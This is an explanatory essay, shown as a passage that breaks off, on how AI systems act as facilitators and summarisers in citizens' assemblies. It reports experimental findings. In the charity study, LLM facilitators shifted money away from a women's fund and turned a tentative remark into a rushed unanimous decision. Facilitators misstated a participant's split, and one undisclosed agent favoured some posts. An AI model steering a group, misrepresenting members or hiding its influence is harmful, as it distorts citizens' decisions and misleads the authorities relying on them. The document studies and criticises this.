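# How AI systems should behave in citizens' assemblies and other deliberative forums

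## How citizens' assemblies work and where AI enters them

Organisers of a citizens' assembly pick ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the wider population. The members study a public question, discuss it and recommend what the authorities should do. Smaller versions have names such as citizens' jury or citizens' panel. All of these are deliberative forums, a broader term for organised settings, online or in person, where people exchange reasons before they decide or advise. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar lottery-based processes worldwide so far. Governments commissioned many of them, and schools, museums and pension funds have run their own.

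AI systems have begun to transcribe and summarise what members of deliberative forums say, draft statements for a group to accept, and, on some online platforms, run the discussion. The easiest way to see what they change is to compare them with an assembly that doesn't use AI.

### From the question to the official answer

Suppose a city council wants advice on traffic in its centre. *Assembling an Assembly* (Česnulaitytė and Chwalisz, 2023), a guide from the non-profit institute DemocracyNext, describes the steps the council would follow. As the commissioner, the council pays for the assembly, sets the task and promises to respond. The guide's first chapter, *Before the Assembly*, calls for a neutral question in plain language. For example, "How should people and goods move through the centre?" allows more answers than "Where should we ban cars?" The council then hands the work to an operator,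 a separate organisation that has the final say on process, so that the body with a stake in the answer does not also run the assembly.

The operator fills the seats in two draws. It first invites a random sample, often 10,000 to 30,000 people, and anyone invited may volunteer. The volunteers rarely match the population, because poorer people, young people and rural residents accept less often. The second draw corrects for this with quotas for gender, age, location and a marker of social position such as education. Suppose half the population has no degree, but only 250 of 1,000 volunteers lack one. If there are 100 seats, 50 go to those 250 volunteers, who each have a one-in-five chance, and 50 go to the other 750, who each have a one-in-fifteen chance. Everyone had an equal chance of being invited, but the second draw needs unequal odds to make the group representative. DemocracyNext advises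 organisers against hand-picking people to fill gaps, because a member who wasn't chosen by lottery may feel present only to represent a category.

Local assemblies usually have 25 to 40 members, while national ones in Ireland and France have had 100 to 185. The guide sets a minimum of four full days, and many national assemblies have met for 15 to 25 days.

Members begin by learning about the issue. A content group of experts with differing views prepares an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and a list of speakers, who each get the same amount of time. Members question the speakers and can call others if they think a viewpoint is missing. Some speakers are included because the issue has affected them personally. Chwalisz and colleagues count the testimony of people affected by the law among the most consequential moments of the Irish assembly on abortion.

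Members then discuss the issue, mostly in small groups at tables. The OECD survey *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* gives six to eight people as the usual recommended size for a deliberative subgroup. The groups propose options, weigh what each would cost and whom it would hurt, and report back to the full assembly.

Members then write their recommendations. According to DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, these go through several revisions, and it helps to show a draft to the commissioner and other interested parties, who may ask what a phrase means. Members usually write the final text in their own words and always have the last say over it. They vote on each recommendation separately, and only those with at least 75 to 80% support go into the report.

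The members present the report to the council in person. Whether their recommendations are adopted then depends on politics. Most assemblies can only advise, so the guide recommends that the commissioner promise a public response before the first meeting and publish its progress on the recommendations it accepts. Some proposals go to the voters instead. British Columbia's 2004 assembly recommended a new electoral system, which fell short of the 60% it needed in a referendum.

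### What a human facilitator does

Each of those tables needs a facilitator, who keeps time, draws out people who have said little, notices when one member's status is silencing another, lets useful silences last and keeps track of the discussion. Chwalisz and colleagues point out that people cry in these meetings fairly often, and the facilitator has to give them room to recover. The International Association of Facilitators lists planning the group's process and sustaining a participatory environment among a facilitator's core competencies.

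This work is active, but it is not supposed to influence the group's conclusions. The International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004), the profession's ethical standard, calls for "stewardship of process and impartiality toward content". Facilitators set their own opinions aside and try to keep their influence on the outcome small. They seek the group's conscious agreement to the process, and if the group wants to take a direction its sponsors did not plan, they help it do so. They declare conflicts of interest before they accept the work. A facilitator who knows something the group needs may share it, but only after explaining that this is a change of role.

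The code treats any action a facilitator takes as an intervention that may affect the process. Asking a quiet member to speak changes what the group hears, and so does leaving that member alone. The code therefore regulates the facilitator's purpose and conduct much more strictly than their effect on the discussion, which nobody at the table can measure. An AI system's effect can be measured, at least in principle, because researchers can run the same discussion task with many groups, with and without the system.

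### Three goals that compete

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democracies want three things that are hard to have together: political equality, where every voice or vote counts the same; participation, which he calls inclusion, where as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, where people think the issue through. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses this trilemma to explain the interest in AI.

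Existing institutions tend to achieve only two of three goals: equality, participation and deliberation. Mass elections provide equality and participation, but voters can cast a ballot without weighing the arguments. Open online forums let huge numbers of people argue, but organised groups and people with spare time can crowd out the rest. Structured exercises such as assemblies and deliberative polls (in which a random sample answers a survey before and after discussion) provide equality and deliberation but give up participation, since a French assembly of 185 people leaves out more than 60 million others.

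Enlarging the assembly is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. DemocracyNext reports costs ranging from 47,500 US dollars for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a large national one in France, with much of the money going to payments for members and skilled facilitators. An assembly of 150 needs between 19 and 25 small tables running at once, each with its own facilitator, and an assembly of 15,000 would need about a hundred times as many. Chwalisz and colleagues report that there are already too few trained facilitators to meet demand. Someone must also read and make sense of what all those tables produce. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) traces the fascination with technology among supporters of deliberative democracy to this old frustration that careful dialogue works well in small groups but is hard to scale up.

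AI is appealing because it might facilitate, read and draft at a cost that hardly rises with the number of participants. Even before there is evidence on how well it performs, there are two reasons for caution. The OECD observes that no such tool can fix one of the most common failures of public participation, which is that the authority ignores the result. Having more members does not prevent this. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that an assembly is also a place where people practise listening, giving reasons and reaching a judgement together, so a machine that does this work for them may deliver the recommendation but remove much of the assembly's value. They would judge a tool by whether members can still do these things once it is gone. They concede that few deliberation tools have faced that test, so their distinction between good and bad uses rests mostly on argument.

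### The roles AI takes

People used software in public deliberation before the current generation of AI. Platforms such as Pol.is let large numbers of people vote on one another's short statements, then group voters by patterns of agreement. These platforms make little use of the reasons people give.

A large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, can work with the reasons members give. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions. Given a transcript, it can write a reply, a summary or a proposal in ordinary language. Nobody writes the rules for how it weighs one member's remark against another's. Tessler and colleagues think this makes the model versatile but also creates a problem for legitimacy, because participants cannot easily trace how their words led to the model's output.

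The OECD sorted 50 cases from 22 countries into nine kinds of use, including translation, transcription and chatbots that answer questions about how to take part. Five roles most directly affect what members say to one another and what they recommend.

| Role | What the AI takes in | What it produces | Who sees the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | A live discussion, including who has spoken and for how long | Questions, prompts, turns to speak, signals to move on | The whole table, or one member or human facilitator in private |
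| Summariser | Transcripts, notes or written comments, often from many tables | Themes, summaries, lists of agreements and disputes | Members, facilitators, the report's writers and the commissioner |
| Drafter of group statements | Each member's opinion, and later their criticisms of a draft | A group statement: a text for members to accept as their common view | All members, and the public if the text reaches the report |
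| Simulated stakeholder | A description of a kind of person who is absent, with the discussion or draft so far | That character's likely concerns and objections | The members in discussion |
| AI delegate | One real person's stated views or past choices | Arguments or votes on that person's behalf | Other participants or delegates, and whoever counts the result |

Systems that help facilitate a discussion vary in how much they control it. Stanford University's online deliberation platform gives every participant in a small group the same speaking time and stops people when theirs runs out. A more limited system only alerts a human facilitator privately that someone has not spoken yet.

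An AI summariser works after the discussion, unlike a facilitator, but it can still shape what members know. In an assembly with 20 tables, each member hears only one table at a time and relies on the summary to learn what the other 19 discussed. If the summary leaves out an objection, most members will never learn that anyone raised it. Organisers can have a person check the summaries. In a 40-member assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, facilitators reviewed AI summaries in seven languages before members saw them.

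AI can influence the decision more directly when it drafts a group statement, because the group may adopt the draft as its decision. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which predicts how each participant would rank many possible statements and offers the group the predicted winner. This appears to conflict with the custom that members write recommendations in their own words, though the conflict is less serious if members can freely reject or rewrite the draft.

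The last two roles both add a voice that belongs to nobody in the room. A simulated stakeholder portrays a type of person, such as a night-shift nurse who drives into the centre because no bus runs at five in the morning. No actual nurse has authorised what it says or can correct it. DemocracyNext's argument against hand-picking members applies more strongly here, because the character consists only of its category. An AI delegate stands in for a particular person, who could in principle check what it said and take it back. Chwalisz and colleagues consider the delegate the clearest case of a tool that defeats the purpose of deliberation, because its owner never has to listen to anyone or reconsider anything. Its defenders can answer that most people will never be invited to an assembly and would otherwise not be heard.

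A single product may combine several of these roles. A system that facilitates a table's discussion, summarises it and then drafts the statement can shape the same recommendation at three stages, and each later stage builds on the output of the one before.

### Neutrality, deference and disclosure

Neutrality means that the AI favours no side in how it treats participants, what it says about the question or how it affects the outcome. Deference means that it leaves judgements to the members, who also have the final say on what they meant or decided. Disclosure means that organisers tell participants and the public that an AI is involved, what it does, who controls it and how they used its output. Each has a precedent in the facilitators' code, which requires facilitators to be impartial, respect the group's autonomy and be open about conflicts of interest.

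An AI chatbot can also fail in all three ways in a private conversation. It may lean towards one side of a political question, or misstate what its user believes. But the user can argue, ask again or close the window, and any harm starts with one person's opinion. Popular chatbots talk to so many people that small biases still add up, but their effects are spread across many separate lives and decisions.

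A biased human facilitator affects one table of seven, and members of other tables may notice in the full session that its result is odd. If the same model runs all 20 tables, it can lean the same way at every one, so members have no differing table to compare against. A shared summary or draft also reaches every member at once. The voting threshold then magnifies small shifts. With 150 members and an 80% rule, a recommendation with 120 supporters enters the report and one with 119 does not, so a summary that changes one person's mind can change what the assembly tells the government.

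The recommendation also carries an authority that a chatbot's answer lacks. A council takes it seriously because a cross-section of the city studied the matter for days and reached the conclusion themselves. If part of the conclusion came from the software, the council still credits it to the citizens. The public can't count on the council to catch a resulting error, either. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. Councillors receive a list of recommendations and vote totals, which would not reveal that a summary from the second weekend was slanted.

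## AI as facilitator of a live discussion

The facilitator of a small group has to decide many times an hour whether to speak, what to say, and whether to address the whole group or one person. Software took over some of these decisions well before language models could follow a conversation. Two of the earlier systems were based on nearly opposite views of how much a facilitator should do.

### Queues, timers and fixed rules

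*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how Stanford University's online platform, which began in 2018, runs video discussions among 8 to 15 people without a character that talks to the group. Anyone who wants to talk joins a visible queue. The software caps the length of each turn, moves the group through a prepared agenda and displays arguments that the organisers have vetted. If someone stays quiet, a private message invites them to speak and may suggest a vetted argument that the group has hardly discussed. The platform never summarises the discussion, corrects a false statement or asks for consensus. Its designers took these limits from the guidelines for human moderators in Fishkin's deliberative polls, which include "Less intervention is better".

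More than 30,000 people had used the platform by December 2025. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, to meet by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. So a deliberative poll may not need a human moderator, even when the software replacing the moderator does very little. But unlike an assembly, a deliberative poll doesn't ask its members to agree on a text.

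D-Agree is a text-based discussion platform from Japan. Its developers wanted an agent that would post messages by itself and "lead discussion towards general consensus-building" (*Meeting the SDGs*, 2021). The agent sorts each post into issues, ideas, and arguments for or against, then replies according to written rules. If someone posts an idea without a reason, for instance, the agent asks for one.

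*Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of D-Agree with 240 Afghans, who discussed the fall of Kabul in groups of four. Participants, especially women, put forward more ideas when they interacted only with women or with the agent. The researchers did not reveal the agent's identity beforehand, and in mixed groups they programmed it to react more positively to women's posts to find out whether encouragement could offset the inhibition women might feel among men. An assembly would find it hard to defend doing the same without telling its members.

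AI facilitators that follow rules written in advance also make conversation stiff. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) repeats the criticism that these agents' messages sounded unnatural and made people engage less. An LLM is less stiff, but its designers have to stop it from responding to everything.

### Deciding when to speak

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a facilitator designed mainly to address this problem. It works in a text chat among three people and uses OpenAI's GPT-5 twice, first to assess whether a message would help and then to write it.

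Every ten seconds the system checks the chat for new messages. When it finds one, the model reads the transcript and scores three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be then. The interventions are a summary of the discussion, a nudge to someone who has said little, and a devil's-advocate message, which argues for an alternative to the choice the group is settling on.

Under the researchers' instructions, a summary scores higher when people are discussing several things in parallel or asking what they have covered. A nudge scores higher when one person has been silent for the last eight to ten messages. The devil's advocate scores higher when everyone agrees quickly and nobody has raised an objection. All three score lower when the discussion has just begun, or when the facilitator made the same kind of intervention within about the last five messages.

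The system then uses only the highest score. If that score is 70 or less, the system posts nothing. If it is above 70, the model writes a message of fewer than 75 words, under instructions not to invent information or say which criteria matter most. Before posting, the system checks the chat again and, if anyone has written something new, discards the message and starts over with the updated conversation.

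The last check keeps the facilitator from posting a message that became outdated while the model was writing it. Suppose two members have agreed on a candidate while the third, Sam, has been silent, and the model scores a nudge at 85. While it is writing "Sam, what do you think?", Sam posts a long objection. Without the check, the facilitator would ask Sam to speak just after he had spoken, and the other two might answer the facilitator instead of the objection.

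### A task with a hidden right answer

Córdova and colleagues tested the system on a hidden-profile task, a standard exercise in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what each member knows. Three people choose among three candidates for a professorship. The right candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes, such as citations or teaching. Everyone sees the ratings for four attributes, and each member also sees the ratings for two that the others can't see. The researchers distributed the ratings so that each member starts with a different favourite.

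| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The group, if it shares everything | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A wins if the members share all their ratings. But only member 3 knows that A is exceptional in collaborations, and member 3 initially prefers C. If member 3 never mentions that strength and the others share everything, the three candidates tie. Real groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

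The researchers randomly assigned 138 groups to have no facilitator, one shared facilitator that posted to everyone, or a private facilitator for each member. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the other two conditions. The odds of success were about 2.7 times as high with either kind of facilitator as with none, but with so few groups the plausible range is 1.15 to 6.3.

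Shared and private facilitators seem to have helped in different ways. Groups without a facilitator brought up an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the right candidate. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up 2.3, a statistically significant increase, while those with private facilitators brought up 1.9, which could be chance. Private facilitators roughly halved how often members restated public facts, after adjusting for how much a group talked and how many facts it covered.

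Neither version made participation more equal. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 when one person writes everything. The coefficient averaged about 0.19 and did not differ across conditions. The groups were already fairly balanced, so the nudges had little imbalance to correct.

Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from people being more willing to agree. Facilitated groups sent almost 60% more messages endorsing a choice, and their odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were more than four times as high. Only a unanimous vote could count as correct, so a group failed if two members had the right answer and the third disagreed. Helping the third member to agree is useful when the answer is right, but in an assembly divided over values, the same effect would put pressure on a minority.

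The shared version's instructions also listed the attributes on which each member held private information, though the facilitator never saw the candidates' ratings. No assembly could give an AI this help, because nobody can tell it in advance which member knows, for example, why a local bus is always late.

### More facts but no better decisions

An earlier and larger experiment with the same kind of task had a less encouraging result. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; first posted August 2025) gave 281 five-person groups ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and the rest had OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were participants without special training, and they received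 the same core instructions as the model, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons.

Groups facilitated by the LLM mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator, and about two and a half more than groups with a human one. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the LLM-facilitated groups, compared with 47% of the human-facilitated groups and 39% of the groups without a facilitator.

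The groups' decisions did not improve. Groups chose the best city 31% of the time without help, 21% after seeing the message, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with the LLM. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen if it had added up the good and bad facts its members mentioned. By that count, 63% of the LLM's groups had heard enough to pick the best city, but most of those groups didn't pick it. Every member's briefing had made the same second-best city look like the best, and members continued to give more weight to facts about that city than to facts about its rivals.

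The model posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Its messages averaged 79 words, against 9 for the human facilitators, and 68% of them addressed participants directly, against 25% for the humans. Participants rated the model better at drawing out information and summarising, but also more distracting. They disagreed about its direct appeals. One person said the facilitator "reminded me to start sharing more", while another felt singled out.

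### Dividing real money among charities

Most questions that reach an assembly have no single correct answer. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested facilitators on a question of preference. Their 879 participants worked in groups of three. In each round, every member privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes, then divided the budget again. These choices determined how the researchers shared 7,200 US dollars among nine charities. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over the payout, so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

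The researchers ran two studies. The first, with 204 people, compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had only a brief instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, compared rounds without a facilitator to rounds in which Gemini followed one of two sets of more detailed instructions. Under one set, Gemini summarised viewpoints and suggested next steps. Under the other, it watched for listed problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and spoke only when it detected one. Both sets included instructions to stay neutral and write no more than three sentences at a time.

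Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus. On a scale where 100 means full agreement, groups without a facilitator gained an average of 28.9 points during the discussion. Groups with the summarising version of the facilitator gained 31.8, and those with the problem-spotting version gained 26.4. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended at 100.

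Participants still clearly preferred to have a facilitator. Those who wanted one often said it gave the discussion structure, asked useful questions or made sure everyone was heard. People who preferred to talk without one mostly said their group agreed anyway.

#### A shift in where the money went

The AI facilitators barely changed how much groups agreed, but they did change some of the decisions. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Each round divided the budget among three charities, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. Nobody had instructed the model to disfavour women's causes, but this is still steering, which is a measurable shift in a group's decision that the AI's presence causes, intended or not.

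Parisi and colleagues suspect that the cause is repetition. When a facilitator restates one member's unusual proposal, the figure becomes an anchor that later suggestions stay close to. It may also look more legitimate because a supposedly neutral party has written it down. This explanation fits the transcripts, which contain many restated splits, and the finding that the shifts were larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more.

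A transcript from the first study shows how this could happen. A group was dividing money between two animal charities and a charity for orphans. One member had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing but offered to change. The facilitator restated both splits and asked whether the group was firm on leaving the orphans out. The first member replied that 50/50/0 would be fine too. The facilitator put that forward as the group's proposal, asked each person in turn to confirm it, and announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes into a five-minute discussion. The group might have reached the same decision anyway, but the facilitator did a lot to turn a tentative remark into the result.

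This explanation is unproven, because the researchers did not design the study to test for steering and describe this analysis as exploratory. The larger shift also came from the problem-spotting facilitator, although restating people's views was mainly the other version's job. A direct test would run the same facilitator with and without permission to repeat proposals.

#### An illusion of inclusion

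Many participants praised the facilitators for including everyone, but the number of messages each member sent varied about as much with a facilitator as without one. Members also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. In the first study, where the models were not instructed to be brief, Gemini wrote more than four times as many words as the three people combined.

Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence that people felt more included is weaker than the phrase suggests. It comes from written comments in which participants explained why they liked a facilitator. When the researchers asked everyone after each round whether they had felt heard and understood, the average rating was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The study does show that people can prefer a facilitator, and credit it with fairness, when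 it hasn't changed who speaks, so [preference ratings](#) are a poor guide to how well it works.

### Why the results differ

A facilitator could be useful in the hiring task because each member held facts that the others lacked, and missing one of them could keep the group from the right answer. In the charity task, everyone had the same information and no fact could settle the matter. Members learned one another's preferences within a few messages. After that, a facilitator could only help them compromise, and most groups did that by themselves.

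The gap between the two hidden-profile experiments is harder to explain. Córdova and colleagues credit the design of their AI facilitator, which speaks when needed and argues against early agreement, while GPT-4o in the city task posted on a timer and mainly collected facts. But the tasks differed too. The hiring groups knew to identify the best candidate by counting exceptional ratings, and their members began with three different favourites. The city groups had to judge how much each fact mattered, and all five members began by favouring the same wrong city. New facts can settle a three-way disagreement more easily than they can overturn a shared first impression. The experiments also used different models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better timing.

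An assembly has to pool what its members know and decide what they want. When members discuss traffic in the city centre, a delivery driver may know that a proposed closure would block the only loading bay, and a facilitator can help by drawing this out. Members also have to decide whether quieter streets are worth longer deliveries, which is a matter of priorities. The experiments give some support for using an AI facilitator while members pool what they know, but much less for using one while they decide what they want, when steering would also be hardest to notice.

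Even this is an extrapolation, because all three experiments put strangers in a text chat for about ten minutes or less, whereas assembly members talk face to face over several days and come to know one another. None of the experiments compared an LLM with a trained facilitator.

### Equal time is not equal voice

Stanford's queue and the participation measures in these experiments are based on the idea that a discussion is fairer when people contribute similar amounts. But people can speak equally without being listened to equally. A member who sends "ok" five times scores as well on a count of messages as one who makes five arguments. Someone working in a second language may need three minutes to make a point that a practised speaker makes in one, so an identical cap on each turn leaves them with less. Others may ignore what a low-status member says, however long that member speaks. Getting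 something said may also change little. In the city experiment, the facilitator brought more facts into the discussion, but the groups decided much as they would have without them.

A major advantage of equal speaking time is that anyone can check it. Early in designing the Stanford platform, Gelauff and colleagues tried a weighted queue that distributed speaking slightly more equitably, but the plain queue did better in testing because people could see how it worked. A facilitator that tried to equalise influence would have to judge whose points deserved more attention, which comes close to taking a side.

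A more modest option is for the AI to point out that a contribution has gone unanswered, for example by saying "Nobody has responded to what Amira said about deliveries." This gives Amira's point a hearing without endorsing it. The problem-spotting facilitator in the charity study often did something similar, asking members to react to one another when each was only explaining their own view. Turn-taking didn't become more equal, but counting turns doesn't measure whether people had begun to take one another's points seriously. Parisi and colleagues recommend that future studies measure influence and uptake directly.

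### Private and public nudges

A facilitator can invite a quiet member to speak either in front of everyone or by private message. Public requests put some people on the spot, as the complaints in the city experiment show. Stanford's platform therefore nudges people privately, and Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones.

The study's own participants nevertheless preferred the shared facilitator, rating it higher on seven of eight questions. Some of those with private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages, and one wished the messages were "universal info between all participants". This complaint would be more serious in an assembly. The private devil's advocate used the information each member held to give that member reasons to reconsider. On a political question, an AI doing this would be making a separate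 case to each citizen, which the others could not see or answer.

An AI facilitator should not discuss the issue under deliberation in private messages to participants. It can privately ask a shy person, "Would you like to add anything?", to spare them embarrassment. Summaries, arguments and counterarguments should go to the whole group, where anyone can dispute them. Organisers should keep a record of the private messages so that others can check that the AI followed this rule.

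### When to speak, how much to say and what to repeat

The evidence favours a facilitator that stays silent unless it has a specific reason to speak. It should wait for a pause, drop a message if the conversation has moved on, and avoid repeating the same kind of intervention in quick succession. Of the three systems, only the one that did all this improved decisions, although its timing may not be the reason. In the charity study, the most common request from critics of the summarising facilitator was that it interrupt less.

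An AI facilitator should be slow to close a discussion. Beacock and Saltz (2025), in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, interviewed 22 professional facilitators, some of whom intervene mainly to stop a group from deciding too soon. They add complexity, play devil's advocate or remind people that there may be no single right answer. Most of the 22 also doubted that saving time is always useful, because people often need time to listen and reconsider. An AI instructed to reach consensus will tend to close the discussion too soon, as one did when it announced a decision with two minutes left. Organisers should tell the AI to help the group examine the question and to let members say when they are finished.

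An AI facilitator's messages should be short, ideally a sentence or two. People in the hiring experiment wrote about eight words at a time, so even with a 75-word limit, the facilitator could write messages about nine times as long as theirs. Long messages push other people's comments up the screen and take time to read. They are more disruptive when an AI speaks aloud at a table, since nobody else can talk until it stops. No experiment has varied length alone, so the best limit is unknown, but a facilitator that writes more than all the members combined is clearly writing too much.

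An AI facilitator should take the most care when restating proposals, because it can change the outcome while appearing only to keep notes. If it repeats one proposal, it should repeat all those still under discussion, with equal prominence and in the members' own terms. It should not turn a passing remark into a firm figure or add options of its own. In one charity discussion, GPT-5 mini opened with three ways to split the money before anyone had suggested a number, and one participant picked the second. It also repeatedly averaged the members' figures and asked for only small changes, so its averages became the starting point for the rest of the conversation.

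The AI facilitator also got one person's position wrong. A participant wrote "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator's next average still gave the rainforest 40. The discussion ended before anyone could correct it. An AI facilitator should therefore ask people whether it has understood them before it builds on what they said. The professionals Beacock and Saltz interviewed likewise thought that members should be able to endorse or challenge whatever the AI wrote about them in live summaries. They welcomed an overview on the human facilitator's screen, but warned that showing it to participants could steer the outcome.

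## AI as summariser of what people said

A member's words usually go through four steps before they reach the council. Software transcribes the speech, sorts the transcript into themes and writes a summary, and then someone writes the report. A contribution can disappear or change at any of these steps.

Suppose ten residents discuss a proposed bus lane on their high street. Eight support it. A shopkeeper opposes it because his customers would lose their parking. The tenth, Denise, uses a wheelchair, and the lane would remove the only bay where her taxi has room to lower its ramp. She would accept the lane if the council moved the bay round the corner.

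### From speech to transcript

Developers judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. This rate gives every error the same weight. If Denise says "My taxi can't stop anywhere else" and the software writes "can" instead of "can't", it reverses her point, but this counts as one error in six words, the same as writing "cab" instead of "taxi".

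Speech recognisers make far more of these errors with some speakers than with others. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings of accented English. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, in one set, a 2023 system from Meta had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier OpenAI system. So organisers can't assume a newer system is better, and should test it on voices like their members'.

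*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reviews research that found speech recognition systems also do worse with speech affected by Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome or cognitive impairment. So some of the people most likely to raise an access problem are also among the most likely to have their words transcribed wrongly.

*PUBLICSPEAK* (2025), which presents a system for finding public comments in council recordings, describes speakers who left their microphones off and audiences who drowned speakers out. The transcripts also contained invented text, often where the software had cut the audio into clips of about a second. Longer clips reduced this problem.

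A transcript can get every word right and still attribute some of them to the wrong person. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which software merged four turns by three people and assigned them all to someone who had only said "Yeah". If the software records Denise's objection as the shopkeeper's, the objection looks like one more complaint from an opponent of the lane.

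### From transcript to theme

Next, the software sorts contributions into themes so that people can compare and count them. Denise's remark could correctly go under "parking", "disability access" or "taxis". But if it goes under "parking", she and the shopkeeper are counted as two residents worried about parking, and the council might respond with a car park that is no use to her.

Models often disagree about such choices. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models' judgments of whether a comment supported or opposed the rule matched human labels 91 to 96% of the time. But when the models named the themes themselves, all four chose the same one for only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings. Using a fixed list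 of 17 themes from experts raised this to 29.9%. So testing whether software can tell support from opposition reveals little about how it handles people's reasons. Such a test would also have no category for Denise, who is neither for nor against.

Themes from LLMs may also be too broad. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), an LLM produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers found nine themes, three of which were missing from GPT-4o's results. The humans paid more attention to distress and personal circumstances. Both comparisons were small, and the second used an older model, but a theme based on one person's circumstances is easy to merge into a larger one.

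A much bigger test was more reassuring. Consult, a UK government tool, suggests themes for officials to approve, then uses an LLM to assign them to responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the team that built the tool, had 125 people review 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits. In the main phase, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. Two people who reviewed the same response were in exact agreement only 65% of the time. The team found no difference in performance by disability status.

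But the comparison favours the software, because every reviewer started with Consult's answer on the screen. Anyone who clicked through without thinking counted as agreeing with it, and the median review took 19 seconds. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so in their judgement Consult mostly erred by leaving themes out. The team also tested whether these errors changed the ranking of themes, but excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses. In an assembly of 150, that would exclude an objection shared by seven people. The government plans a full rollout in 2027, according to *Consult* (2026), the tool's sign-up page.

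### From themes to summary

An LLM might summarise the bus-lane discussion like this:

> Residents welcomed the bus lane, which they expect to bring faster journeys and a more pleasant high street. They recognised some concerns about parking but felt that the benefits outweighed them.

This reads well, but it turns eight people into "residents" and the shopkeeper's opposition into a concern. Denise's objection is gone. The final clause also reports a judgement that the group never made. A better summary would be:

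> Eight of the ten residents support the bus lane, mostly because they want faster journeys. One opposes it because his customers would lose their parking. The tenth, a wheelchair user, would lose the only bay where her taxi can lower its ramp. She would accept the lane if the council moved the bay round the corner, but nobody responded to her point.

The better version is longer, but lack of space doesn't excuse the first one, which has 31 words. All three positions fit in 19 words: "Eight of ten support the lane, one opposes it over parking, and one would lose her only wheelchair-taxi bay."

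*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLMs often smooth over disagreement when they combine conflicting opinions. The models produce a coherent text by putting the majority's view in place of the disagreement.

### How well minority opinions survive

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with a dataset, DeliberationBank. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The others were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

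Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared the summary with another one.

The researchers used these judgements to train an evaluator, DeliberationJudge, which scored summaries by 18 models from 0 to 1. Average scores across the four dimensions ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100 opinions.

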